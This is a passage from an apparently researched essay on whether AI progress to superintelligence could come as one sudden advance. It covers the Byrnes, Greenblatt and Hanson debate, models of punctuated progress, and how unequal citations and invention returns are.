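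Other researchers are already looking for alternatives to language models. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the work of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, on systems that predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of each word or pixel.

### Would weaker versions come first?

Byrnes argues that such a method could still be undiscovered despite the money at stake. He accepts that profitable ideas rarely go unnoticed for long, but gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples that arguably did. A valuable result can elude people for a long time even when they know what they are looking for. He cites the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes also expects language models to help find the new method only as ordinary research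 aids, comparable to a search engine. If they become able to do original research on learning algorithms, they might find it sooner than people would.

Christiano's argument from competition suggests that a less efficient version of the method should come first. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, developed this objection in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, someone will use a far larger cluster to train a cruder system that can automate much of AI research. Developers might also combine early versions of the method with language models, which would spread out the gains. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress either. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developers needed many years to reach today's models.

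Byrnes and Greenblatt also read the history of Go differently. Byrnes says that getting a program like AlphaGo Zero to the level of a skilled human is hard, but that making it superhuman after that takes very little extra work. By Greenblatt's reading, the program went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. But he estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman would take 30 to 300 times as much compute if developers tuned the program at each stage. He also notes that Go and chess programs took many years to cross the human range.

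Byrnes replies that for progress to be smooth, some bottleneck must let systems do impressive work but hold them below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't think of one. Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on 20 separate innovations. Evolution works by small steps, so each should have been useful when it appeared, and AI researchers might need a long time to find them all. But researchers needn't find them in the order that evolution did. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working engines, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

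Greenblatt's objection seems stronger on how much compute a new method would need. New methods usually start out inefficient, and large AI companies have enough computers to run an inefficient version early. For Byrnes's scenario to happen, those companies would have to either overlook the method until it needs little compute or get nothing impressive from it at any scale.

Steady progress in language models is also evidence against Byrnes's view if it comes from thousands of small discoveries about learning algorithms, because a new method would presumably need thousands of its own. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes replies that better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency by an estimated factor of less than ten since 2018, leaving aside the transformer and the correction to how developers set its size. He checks this against nanochat, a small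 model that matched GPT-2 on a set of tests seven years later at about one 600th of the cost. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, better learning algorithms for 5 and better use of the chips for 2.5. On this reading, researchers get close to the limit of a method fairly soon after finding it. Byrnes calls the split a plausibility check and doesn't regard the history of language models as strong evidence either way.

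A new method might also continue the existing trend. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that companies will keep scaling language models for as long as that works. If it stops working, they will try the alternatives they already know about, and progress will resume from where it left off. He still thinks a new method could be close. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a long wait will probably last about as long again. His figures fit the formula *t*/(*t* + *a*) for the chance of another comparable advance within *t* years, where *a* is the number of years since the last one. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally large advance within three years and a 50 per cent chance within nine.

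The warning time could also be shorter than it was for the transformer. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up. He argues that they now have the computers, so they could apply a new idea at full scale almost at once.

### Working before the idea appears

If a decisive idea could arrive in any year, waiting for signs of it is risky even when the average wait is long. Hanson rejects the premise that progress would come in one lump. But he told AI Impacts that if it did, with an average wait of 200 years, the chance of the lump arriving next year would be half a per cent, and he agreed that this would be high enough to justify acting now. If the necessary safety research took 20 years, starting today would leave about a 10 per cent chance of the lump arriving before the research was finished. Starting in 30 years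 would raise that chance to about 22 per cent.

Byrnes's dates leave much less time to prepare. If every year in his 5-to-25-year range were equally likely, a ten-year research programme would have a 25% chance of finishing too late if it began immediately, and a 50% chance if it began five years later. He therefore wants researchers to work out how to give such a system safe motives, and how to test it in isolation, while the method for building it is still obscure or even undiscovered.

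Several safeguards that suit language models would do little in Byrnes's scenario. Governments can't watch everyone who owns a handful of chips the way they can watch a few giant data centres. Companies would have little experience of weaker versions in public use, because the strong version might arrive before anybody released a weak one. Developers couldn't count on the new systems to help with safety research, since Byrnes expects that any system good enough to help could more easily invent superintelligence. A single group with a long lead and good secrecy could slow down to run tests, but he thinks this would gain months at best.

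Hanson's complaint that safety researchers need concrete designs also applies to preparing for an unknown method. Byrnes answers that brains already exist, so researchers can study how they learn and where their motives come from. This helps only if the decisive idea turns out to be brain-like. Secure facilities for testing an unfamiliar system would be useful in more cases, and people can start building them without knowing the method.

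## The case for rare resets and long refinement

A third view holds that progress needs both kinds of advance. A new approach to a problem allows improvements that were impossible under the old one. People find the easy improvements quickly, but the harder ones take longer, and eventually the field stalls until someone improves a part that was hard to improve or finds another approach. Supporters therefore expect short bursts of progress between long stalls.

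### Macroinventions and dominant designs

The economic historian Joel Mokyr called the two kinds of advance macroinventions and microinventions in *The Lever of Riches* (1990). Nuvolari (2026), in *Innovation as economic history*, quotes his definition of microinventions as "small, incremental steps that improve, adapt and streamline existing techniques". A macroinvention is "a radical new idea, without a clear precedent".

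Mokyr thought that microinventions and macroinventions had different causes. Inventors make microinventions in response to prices, profits and institutions. Macroinventions usually come from lucky breakthroughs and depend only weakly on economic incentives. Nuvolari compares a macroinvention to the start of one of Kuhn's paradigms, after which engineers have a new series of problems to solve. If Mokyr is right, a rise in research spending is a good reason to expect faster refinement but a poor guide to when the next macroinvention will arrive.

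In 1990 the management scholars Anderson and Tushman described a repeating cycle. A technological breakthrough starts an "era of ferment", in which companies try competing designs. One becomes the dominant design, and companies then improve it in small steps until another breakthrough restarts the cycle. They studied cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. Where patents were not a significant factor, each industry generally settled on a single design after a breakthrough. The breakthrough design never became the dominant one, and the dominant design lagged behind the best performance available at the time.

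Eras of ferment accounted for most of the technical progress in these industries. Enos's figures for petrol seem to conflict with this, since they show larger gains from improvement, but his improvement phase began with the first commercial plant and so probably included some of what Anderson and Tushman would call an era of ferment.

*Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) reports that scholars disagree about how often the cycle repeats. Some find that a product acquires a dominant design once and keeps it, while others find repeated cycles. The level of detail affects the answer. In cars, the internal combustion engine had beaten steam and electric engines by 1902, and the V8 engine became the standard in the 1930s. A historian who looks only at the type of engine could count one reset followed by decades of refinement, while one who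 also looks at the cylinder layout could count two resets. Anderson and Tushman require a dominant design to hold more than half of new sales for at least four years, so they can identify one only in retrospect.

### Nine sets of attempts

Industrial histories rarely include all the failed attempts between successes. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) covers about 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks, and most of the solutions brought no improvement. The table shows the paper's nine datasets.

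| Dataset | Tasks | Attempts | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Biomedical computing contests | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Kaggle data science contests | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| TopCoder data science contests | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
| MATLAB programming contests | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
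| Formula 1 racing circuits | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

Every task has a numerical measure of success. For superconductors, it is the critical temperature, below which a material conducts electricity without resistance. For protein structures, it is how well a proposed structure fits the experimental data. In the wheel-building experiments, chains of volunteers took turns improving a physical wheel.

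A frontier record is an attempt that beats every earlier attempt at the same task, and the first attempt always counts as one. If six attempts score 50, 47, 62, 60, 61 and 70 in that order, the records are 50, 62 and 70. Yin and Wang number the attempts in order, so a wait of ten means ten attempts, however long they took.

Kaggle supplies 85 per cent of all the attempts, but Yin and Wang found similar patterns in each of the nine datasets. The AI data are thinner, with an average of 27 algorithms per benchmark, and come from a site that tracked published research. Researchers are probably less likely to publish an algorithm that performs badly, so there were probably more attempts between AI records than were recorded.

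### Stalls and bursts

Luck would produce some records even if nobody learned anything. Suppose every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution. The best of the first *n* attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the *n*th attempt has a 1/*n* chance of being a record (Berdahl, Bhat and colleagues, *On the Records*, 2017). The tenth attempt has a 10 per cent chance and the thousandth a 0.1 per cent chance. Adding up the chances for 1,000 attempts gives an expected total of about 7.5 records. This total grows roughly as the natural logarithm of *n*, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds only about 2.3 records.

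At the other extreme, if people always built on the best solution and had the same chance of beating it each time, the number of records would grow in proportion to *n*. In all nine datasets, it grew faster than ln *n* but more slowly than *n*. Records became rarer as people kept working on a task, but not as rare as luck alone would make them.

The waits for the next record had a heavy tail, with a tail index of roughly 1 to 2. Because power laws are hard to confirm, Yin and Wang also checked how long the current stall had lasted at each point. If one attempt in 20 set a record throughout, the current stall would average about 20 attempts at any stage, which is 2 per cent of the history after 1,000 attempts and 0.2 per cent after 10,000. In the data, the stall's share of the history stayed nearly constant, so stalls grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

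The longer a task had gone without a new record, the longer the next one tended to take. This helps with short-term forecasts but makes long-term ones harder. If records were independent of each other, the variance in the number of records per task could not exceed the average. Tasks with an average of 25 records would then have a standard deviation of at most 5. Yin and Wang instead found that the standard deviation grew roughly in proportion to the average, so two tasks in the same field could end up with very different numbers of records.

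Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce a similar result. Suppose each attempt has a fixed chance of setting a record, about 1 in 5 on easy tasks and 1 in 50 on hard ones. When the tasks are pooled, longer stalls will tend to be followed by longer waits for the next record, even though a stall doesn't change the chance of a record on any task. This objection applies less to the wheel-building experiments, where every chain worked on the same kind of problem and Yin and Wang still found the link.

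### A model with resets and refinements

Older models reproduce only some of these patterns. Models based on random draws produce heavy-tailed waits, but too few records and no link between past and future waits. Models in which people copy and improve the best solution produce too many records, too regularly. Yin and Wang combine the two kinds of model.

In the model, a solution has a very large number of components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its performance is the weighted sum of those scores. Each attempt is either a reset, which draws a new random score for every component, or a refinement, which copies the best solution so far and draws a new score for one component. If the new score is lower, the refinement fails and the next one tries the same component again. If it is higher, the result is a new record and refinement moves on to the next component. The only adjustable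 number is the share of attempts that are resets.

The table works through eight attempts for a solution with three equally important components, scored out of 10 for convenience.

| Attempt | Move | A | B | C | Total | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reset | 6 | 3 | 8 | 17 | Yes |
| 2 | Refine A | 4 | 3 | 8 | 15 | No |
| 3 | Refine A | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 | Yes |
| 4 | Refine B | 8 | 7 | 8 | 23 | Yes |
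| 5 | Reset | 2 | 6 | 4 | 12 | No |
| 6 | Refine C | 8 | 7 | 3 | 18 | No |
| 7 | Refine C | 8 | 7 | 6 | 21 | No |
| 8 | Reset | 9 | 9 | 7 | 25 | Yes |

People set new records quickly while refining A and B, which start with beatable scores. Progress then stalls on C, because few random draws score above 8. On the eighth attempt, a lucky reset replaces the whole solution, and later refinements start from a score of 25.

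How long a stall lasts depends on the odds of beating a component's old score. The first try on a new component has to beat one random score, so it has an even chance. A failure suggests that the old score was high, which cuts the second try's chance to one in three. After 98 failures, the next try has one chance in 100. In general, the probability that the first *w* tries all fail is 1/(*w* + 1). Nine tries fail to improve about one component in ten, and 99 tries fail to improve about one in a hundred.

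These waits have a tail index of 1, so their theoretical average is infinite. But no observed wait can be longer than the history so far, which keeps the average at about ln *n* after *n* attempts. That gives roughly *n*/ln *n* records. The table compares this with the two simpler patterns.

| Attempts (*n*) | Random draws (ln *n*) | Resets and refinements (*n*/ln *n*) | Constant chance (*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|
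| 100 | 4.6 | 22 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 145 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 1,086 | 10,000 |

The last column assumes that every attempt succeeds. With a constant chance of one in 50, 1,000 attempts would produce only 20 records, so it is better to compare growth rates than totals. As attempts rise from 1,000 to 10,000, the number of records rises by a third under random draws, 7.5-fold in Yin and Wang's model, and tenfold with a constant chance.

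The model also explains why long stalls tend to continue. After *a* failures, the chance that a refinement succeeds within the next *t* attempts is about *t*/(*t* + *a*). Scott Alexander applied the same formula to advances as large as the transformer, but in this model it holds only for refinements. A reset has to beat all earlier resets, so its chance depends on how many people have tried in total, not on the time since the last successful reset, such as the nine years since the transformer.

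### Refinement without resets

Yin and Wang attribute the pattern of bursts and stalls to the interplay between resets and refinements, but resets contribute little to it in their model. The model's main predictions hold for any share of refinements above zero, including 100 per cent. If half of all attempts are resets, refinements produce about 72 records in the first 1,000 attempts, and resets produce at most about seven. Resets mainly make the longest waits rarer. A field could therefore show similar bursts and stalls even if nobody ever replaced the whole approach.

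This result fits Mokyr's claim that macroinventions respond weakly to incentives. Ten times as many attempts would produce roughly 7.5 times as many successful refinements, but only two or three more successful resets. The mixed view would matter much only if each of those resets were large.

In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) measured how large such advances were in the MATLAB contests. Participants had a week to write code for a problem too hard to solve exactly, and for most or all of that time they could copy each other's entries. Only about 6 per cent of entries took the lead, yet the best solution in a contest scored on average 40 times better than the first. Miu and colleagues compared each entry's code with the current leader's, and called entries that closely resembled it "tweaks" and those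 that differed greatly "leaps".

Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, and by 16 to one among those that took the lead. But the average successful leap improved the score by 0.0033 on a common scale, compared with 0.0003 for a tweak. With 16 successful tweaks for each successful leap, these rounded figures imply that tweaks supplied about 60 per cent of the improvement and leaps about 40 per cent. This split probably understates leaps' importance, because many of the tweaks improved code that a leap had introduced.

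A good new approach may also fail to take the lead at first. Among entries that did not take the lead, the most original tended to do worst, and Miu and colleagues warn that people who copy the current leader may neglect a promising alternative. This would rarely happen in Yin and Wang's model. They assume that differences between resets are larger than the total gain from refinements, so a reset that beats all earlier resets also beats the refined frontier. In petrol refining, however, the first Tube and Tank plant needed more labour than the improved Burton plants it replaced, so by that measure it would not have set a record until engineers had refined it.

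Real resets also keep more of the past than those in the model. Successful leaps in the contests drew on an average of about three recent entries, and Miu and colleagues think these leaps often used old code in new ways. A researcher trying to anticipate a reset may therefore find some of its parts in earlier work.

### Access to the best solution

If most records come from refining the best solution, records should fall faster when everyone can see that solution. Yin and Wang could test this because the MATLAB contests changed their rules. Six early contests published entries from the start, while 13 later ones kept them secret for the first two days. Yin and Wang compared this secret phase with the first two days of the fully open contests, and with the open phase of the 13 later contests. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as secret ones over the same length of time.

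The phases differed in more than secrecy. According to Miu and colleagues, participants could not see even their own scores on the first day, and on the second they could see only how their entries ranked. This made it hard to tell how much a change had helped, so poor feedback may explain some of the 2.3-fold difference. In the later contests, participants also had more experience by the open phase, because it came after the secret one. But records normally become rarer as a contest goes on, which should have made the open phase look slower.

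When participants keep their solutions private, only the current record holder can refine the best one. Everybody else has to improve a weaker solution or find a better approach from scratch. The model predicts that the record holder's chance of success per attempt will fall as 1/ln *n* and everybody else's as 1/*n*. Between the 100th and the 10,000th attempt, the record holder's chance would halve, and everybody else's would fall a hundredfold.

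Yin and Wang found that record holders in data science contests kept setting records at a nearly constant rate over long stretches, while the rate for other participants fell roughly as 1/*n*. Skill may explain some of this gap, since record holders are likely to be strong competitors. Yin and Wang suggest that AI companies that keep their best models secret could gain a similar advantage.

### Attempts and years

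A thousand attempts can take a week in a programming contest or decades in a laboratory, so a stall that lasts many attempts may not last many years. Suppose the total number of attempts at a task doubles every year. Even if each attempt were a random draw, the record would still be broken at a steady average rate of about 0.7 times a year.

Berdahl and colleagues studied 171 series of records by date, covering sports, games, biology and technology. Many of the technologies improved steadily. Supercomputer performance and the cost of gene sequencing, for example, improved exponentially at a consistent rate. The most uneven technological series were the tallest buildings and the largest pumpkins. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) found that progress in electronic components, measured by calendar year, was concentrated in a few jumps.

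Turning Yin and Wang's results into a forecast in years requires knowing how many attempts people will make each year. That is especially hard in AI, because companies don't publish most of their experiments and an attempt can be anything from a small change tested overnight to a training run that occupies a data centre for months.

### Counting records without measuring them

Yin and Wang's patterns describe when records are broken, so a record that beats the previous one by 0.01 per cent counts the same as one that doubles it.

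The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, describes a model by Samuel Kortum in which inventors draw ideas at random. A thousand draws will produce a new best idea about 7.5 times on average, whatever distribution the ideas come from, but the amount of progress depends on the distribution's tail. If values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of the thousand will be worth about 0.999, leaving almost nothing to gain from further draws. If values average 1 and larger ones are exponentially rarer, the best will be worth about 7.5. If values start at 1 and follow a power law with a tail index of 1, the best will probably be worth more than 1,000.

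The timing of records would follow the same pattern in all three cases, but a single idea would probably supply a large part of the total value only in the last.

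## How unequal advances are in size

Counting records can't settle whether a few advances hold most of the value. Nobody can directly measure how much an idea adds to knowledge, so researchers commonly use the number of later papers or patents that cite an advance, or the money it earns. Both vary greatly between advances, but a single advance may earn a third of all the money, while none receives more than a small share of all citations.

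### One curve for most fields

In *Universality of citation distributions*, Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008) compared papers, most of them published in 1999, from 14 fields. Raw citation counts differed widely between fields. A paper with 100 citations was about 50 times more common in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering. When they divided each count by the average for its field and year, the scaled counts followed a single lognormal curve, and the natural logarithm of the scaled count had a variance of about 1.3.

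A variance of 1.3 means a standard deviation (σ) of 1.14, so each standard deviation up the curve multiplies a paper's citations by about 3.1. Papers more than *z* standard deviations above the middle of the curve hold a share of all citations equal to Φ(σ − *z*), where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below *x*. The top 1 per cent begins at *z* = 2.33, so its share is Φ(−1.19), or about 12 per cent.

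| Group of papers | Citations needed, relative to the field's average | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 17.7 times | 2.6% |
| Top 1% | 7.4 times | 12% |
| Top 10% | 2.25 times | 44% |
| Top 50% | 0.52 times | 87% |

Larger collections of papers give similar figures. In *The Skewness of Science in 219 Sub-Fields and a Number of Aggregates*, Albarrán, Crespo and colleagues (2010) studied 3.7 million articles and found that the top 9 to 10 per cent received about 44 per cent of citations. *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions* (2016) quotes a 1992 estimate that the most cited half of articles receives nearly 90 per cent of citations.

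These shares put science between the two imagined lognormal fields above, in which the top tenth of advances supplied 28 and 85 per cent of the total. About 13 per cent of papers receive half of all citations, but that half is spread over many papers. Radicchi and colleagues list 8,440 mathematics papers from 1999, and the most cited of them had 191 citations, about 0.4 per cent of the field's total. The highest share for any single paper in their data was just under 5 per cent, in a set of only 444 papers on neuroimaging. If citations measured the size of advances, the best 844 mathematics papers of 1999 would account for nearly half of the field's progress that year, and the single best paper for almost none of it.

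### Fields that don't fit

Radicchi and colleagues had looked at a small sample of fields, but Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked 184, using about 750,000 papers from 1999 and ten years of citations to each. They identified the top 10 per cent of all papers after scaling. If every field had the same scaled distribution, about 10 per cent of each field's papers would be in this group. In 55 fields the proportion was below 9 per cent or above 11 per cent, whereas chance alone would produce about 13 such fields. The proportion ranged from 7 per cent in crystallography to 14 per cent in the materials science of paper and wood. Papers from 1994 showed much the same deviations, so most of them were not peculiar to 1999.

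Uncited papers caused much of the mismatch. Radicchi and colleagues had excluded these papers, which made up about two-thirds of all papers in petroleum and aerospace engineering. When Waltman and colleagues also excluded them, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, compared with about 14 expected by chance. They suggest that the remaining differences may be real, with a few highly influential papers dominating some fields more than others.

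Radicchi and Castellano (2012), in *A reverse engineering approach to the suppression of citation biases*, then measured how the shape of the curve varied. They matched each paper in a field with the paper at the same percentile in science as a whole, and found that the two citation counts were related by *c*′ = *ac*^α, where *c*′ is the count in the field, *c* is the count in all of science, and *a* adjusts for the field's average. A field with a higher α has more unequal citations. In most fields α was close to 0.85, so their curves had nearly the same shape. Agronomy was lower, at 0.77. Software engineering was much higher, at 1.19, and over almost thirty years it never fell below 1.04.

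If a typical field has a σ of 1.14, these exponents imply a σ of about 1.6 for software engineering, and the top tenth of its papers would receive about 62 per cent of its citations. So citations in at least one branch of computing were unusually unequal long before the recent rise of AI. This complicates Hanson's proposal to compare machine learning with other fields, because an unusual result might reflect how computer scientists in general cite each other.

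### Why citations may hide the sizes of ideas

Most fields could have similar citation curves even if their ideas differed greatly in size. Researchers often find a paper through other papers that cite it, so a paper with many citations tends to attract more, an effect called cumulative advantage. *Citation models and research evaluation* (Traag, 2022) describes Derek de Solla Price's 1976 model, in which each new paper cites earlier ones in proportion to the citations they already have. The model produces a heavy-tailed distribution of citations even though it includes no differences in quality.

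This effect can be strong even between two equally good papers. Suppose each starts with one citation, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability proportional to its current count. When they have 100 citations between them, every split from 1 and 99 to 99 and 1 is equally likely, so there is about a one-in-five chance that one of the papers has at least 90.

Cumulative advantage can also magnify real differences between papers. Traag describes a later model in which each paper has a fixed appeal, λ, and its citations eventually become proportional to *e*^λ − 1. A paper with an appeal of 3 would end up with about eleven times as many citations as a paper with an appeal of 1.

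It is hard to tell from citation data how much cumulative advantage contributes. A paper that earns ten citations a year on merit will always have more past and future citations than a paper that earns one a year. Past and future citations would therefore be correlated even if past citations influenced nobody. Traag notes that studies have often mistaken this correlation for proof of cumulative advantage.

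In *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation*, Golosovsky (2020) argues that the common curve comes mainly from the papers themselves. He followed physics, mathematics and economics papers from 1984 for about 25 years. His model separates direct citations, by authors who found a paper for themselves, from indirect ones, by authors who found it in another paper's references. He used the direct citations to estimate each paper's "fitness", meaning its appeal when published. Fitness had nearly the same lognormal spread in all three fields (σ between 1.08 and 1.13). Indirect citing differed between fields and mostly affected the highly cited papers, especially after many years.

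If Golosovsky is right, citations reflect real differences between papers more than Price's model suggests. But what he calls a paper's fitness covers everything fixed at publication, including the journal and the authors' reputations. He thinks fields may have similar spreads of fitness because they organise research teams in similar hierarchies, and because editors everywhere reject the weakest work. Both explanations could hold even if the best ideas were larger in some fields than in others. The indirect citations also distort the top of the curve most, which is the part we need to judge whether a few advances dominate.

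Two other facts suggest that the curve is weak evidence about ideas. Radicchi and colleagues mention that votes for candidates in proportional elections follow a similar lognormal curve, with a variance of about 1.1. And according to research that Traag reviews, the share of papers that collects 80 per cent of citations rose from a few per cent to between 25 and 30 per cent in the decades before the Second World War. It seems unlikely that scientific ideas became so much more equal in that time. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) makes the general point that even when a citation model fits the data very well, the fit doesn't show what produced the data.

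### Hanson's test on machine learning

Hanson predicted in 2018 that citations in recent machine learning would not be much more unequal than in other fields. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful data for checking this. It covers citations to 60,406 papers from seven leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all papers have the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one paper has them all. The coefficient was between 0.6 and 0.8 for each conference and year.

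The lognormal curve Radicchi and colleagues found has a Gini coefficient of 0.58. The table shows what the higher values would mean if machine learning citations were also lognormal.

| Gini coefficient | Variance of the logarithm | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (common curve) | 1.3 | 12% | 44% |
| 0.60 | 1.4 | 13% | 46% |
| 0.70 | 2.1 | 19% | 57% |
| 0.80 | 3.3 | 30% | 70% |

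Machine learning would look almost the same as other fields at the bottom of the range and far more unequal at the top. NeurIPS, the largest of the seven conferences, was often among the most unequal.

Comparing average and median citations also suggests high inequality. On the common curve, the average paper has 1.9 times as many citations as the median one. At the language-processing conference ACL, the average was 98 and the median 32, a ratio of 3.1. At ICLR, a machine learning conference, they were 230 and 35, a ratio of 6.6. These figures combine papers from eleven years, which exaggerates the gap because older papers have had longer to be cited. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) found that the top 1 per cent of papers at a Brazilian AI conference held 27 per cent of citations, more than twice the share on the common curve. But the study included only 1,046 papers from the conference,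 so the top 1 per cent was about ten papers.

The data appear to go against Hanson's prediction, but the comparison isn't fair. Radicchi and colleagues used a database of journals and left out uncited papers, while Ma and colleagues relied mainly on a different database, Semantic Scholar, and studied only prestigious conferences. Golosovsky found that papers from a single journal often don't follow their field's curve, because journals select different kinds of paper, and the same may be true of conferences. Many of the papers were also recent, and young papers often have no citations yet, which raises the Gini coefficient.

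Hanson's critics could reply that AI became lumpy only recently, in which case inequality should have risen. Ma and colleagues found no steady rise. Most conferences became more equal until about 2019 to 2021, then less equal. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) did find an increase across computer science as a whole. In their data on 7.2 million papers, the Gini coefficient for the citations made each year rose from 0.60 in 2017, when the transformer was introduced, to a peak of 0.69, then fell slightly.

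That increase could have come from a large advance or from a change in what computer scientists study. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 per cent to over 55 per cent between 2017 and 2025. Because average citation counts differ between fields, a change in the mix of fields can change overall inequality even if each field stays the same. Lu and colleagues also found that 54 per cent of the moves researchers made between areas of computer science were into AI. When so many people converge on one approach, its founding papers will collect citations quickly, even if the idea was no larger than earlier ones.

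A second measure from Lu and colleagues illustrates the problem. They calculated how unequally papers' keywords were distributed, as a sign of how narrowly researchers focused their attention. This inequality stayed flat after 2012, when AlexNet, an image-recognition network, started the modern era of deep learning, but rose after 2017. Few people would call AlexNet unimportant, so it seems likely that a measure of attention across all of computer science can miss a large advance while the community working on it is still small.

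In *Beyond Content*, Jie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied 17,942 papers from three leading machine learning conferences and linked differences in citations to the authors' positions in networks of collaborators. A well-connected author's paper may attract more citations than an equally good paper by a less connected one.

Hanson's test therefore can't settle his dispute with Yudkowsky. Citations in machine learning seem somewhat more unequally distributed than the common curve predicts, but this is weak evidence that the field's advances are unusually large. A result in Hanson's favour would have been equally weak evidence that they aren't.

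A fairer comparison would count citations over the same length of time in every field. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) did this for one other branch of computing, counting citations exactly five years after publication. The counts were roughly lognormal, with 267 papers (12.8 per cent) reaching 100 citations and seven passing 1,000. Repeating the count for machine learning and for fast-growing fields outside computing, using one database, would show whether citations in machine learning are unusually distributed, but it wouldn't establish the size of the ideas in the papers.

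### What inventions earn

Financial returns are more unequal than citations. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The most valuable 10 per cent brought in 48 to 93 per cent of the total returns, depending on the data set.

The two ends of that range imply very different gaps between the top tenth of inventions and the rest. Suppose 100 inventions earn $100 million in total. If the top ten take 48 per cent, they average $4.8 million each and the other ninety average about $580,000, roughly an eightfold difference. If the top ten take 93 per cent, the averages are $9.3 million and about $78,000, roughly a 120-fold difference. The 48 per cent figure is close to the 44 per cent for citations, but a lognormal distribution would produce the 93 per cent figure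 only if each standard deviation multiplied an invention's value by about 16.

Scherer and Harhoff conclude that governments shouldn't judge a technology programme by how many of its projects fail, since a few big successes provide most of the benefit. They also warn that funding many projects doesn't remove the risk. If returns followed a bell curve, the average return on 100 independent projects would vary only a tenth as much as the return on one. With returns this unequal, a programme's result can still depend on whether it included a rare success.

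*The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen 2004; journal version 2007) compares patent citations with financial returns. The citation data came from European and US patent office patents and a small set of patents on CT scanners. The financial data came from Harvard University's patent licence income and from surveys in which Dutch and British patent owners estimated their patents' value. The tail index was between 3 and 5 for citations and about 0.7 for returns.

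An index below 1 would make the theoretical average return infinite. Citation indices are much higher for both patents and papers. Albarrán and colleagues found that the index was usually above 2.5 where a power law fitted the most cited papers in a field.

### How to estimate a tail index

Silverberg and Verspagen used the Hill estimator for most of their data. It uses only the values above a chosen cut-off, because the tail index describes only the largest values. It divides each of these values by the cut-off, takes the natural logarithm of each result, and averages the logarithms. The tail index is 1 divided by that average. The table applies this method to two imaginary groups of inventions, with a cut-off of $10 million.

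| Returns above the cut-off ($ million) | Average logarithm | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 12, 13, 15, 20 | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| 12, 18, 40, 100, 150 | 1.43 | 0.7 |

Five values are far too few for a reliable estimate. The standard error is roughly the estimate divided by the square root of the number of values, so an index of 0.7 would be uncertain by about 0.3 with five values and by 0.07 with a hundred. Lowering the cut-off brings in more values, but some of them may not follow a power law. Silverberg and Verspagen used the data to set the cut-offs. They used a related method for the Dutch and British surveys because those surveys grouped values into bands.

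A wide lognormal curve can also look like a power law with a very low index. In the most unequal of Scherer and Harhoff's datasets, the top tenth of inventions takes 93 per cent of the returns. For a large sample from a lognormal curve with the same share, the Hill estimator would give an index of about 0.8 when applied to the top tenth, 1.1 for the top 1 per cent and 1.3 for the top 0.1 per cent. The curve has a finite average, but someone with a small sample could easily conclude that its average was infinite.

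Silverberg and Verspagen thought their distributions looked lognormal overall but had heavier tails. They said only that the average "possibly" does not exist. The Harvard dataset was small, and owners' guesses about their own patents may be unreliable. An index of 0.7 is therefore good evidence that returns are far more unequal than citations, but not that their average is infinite.

### How much one advance can matter

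Whether one advance can matter to a whole field depends on whether the tail index is 0.7 or 3. If the sizes of a field's advances follow a power law with a tail index α below 1, the expected number of other advances larger than a fraction *u* of the largest is *u*^−α − 1. With an index of 0.7, on average 0.6 other advances would be at least half as large as the largest, 4 at least a tenth as large, and 24 at least a hundredth as large.

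Adding up these expected numbers for every *u* from 0 to 1 gives the combined size of all the other advances:

∫₀¹ (*u*^−α − 1) d*u* = α/(1 − α)

The total, including the largest advance, averages 1/(1 − α) times the largest. For an index α of 0.7, that is about 3.3 times. The formula doesn't include the number of advances, so a field with a million advances depends on its largest one about as much as a field with a thousand.

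The result holds only for an index below 1. Above 1, small advances become so numerous that their sum eventually far exceeds the largest one. The table shows how many times larger the total would be than the largest advance, on average.

| Number of advances | Tail index of 0.7 | Tail index of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 28 |
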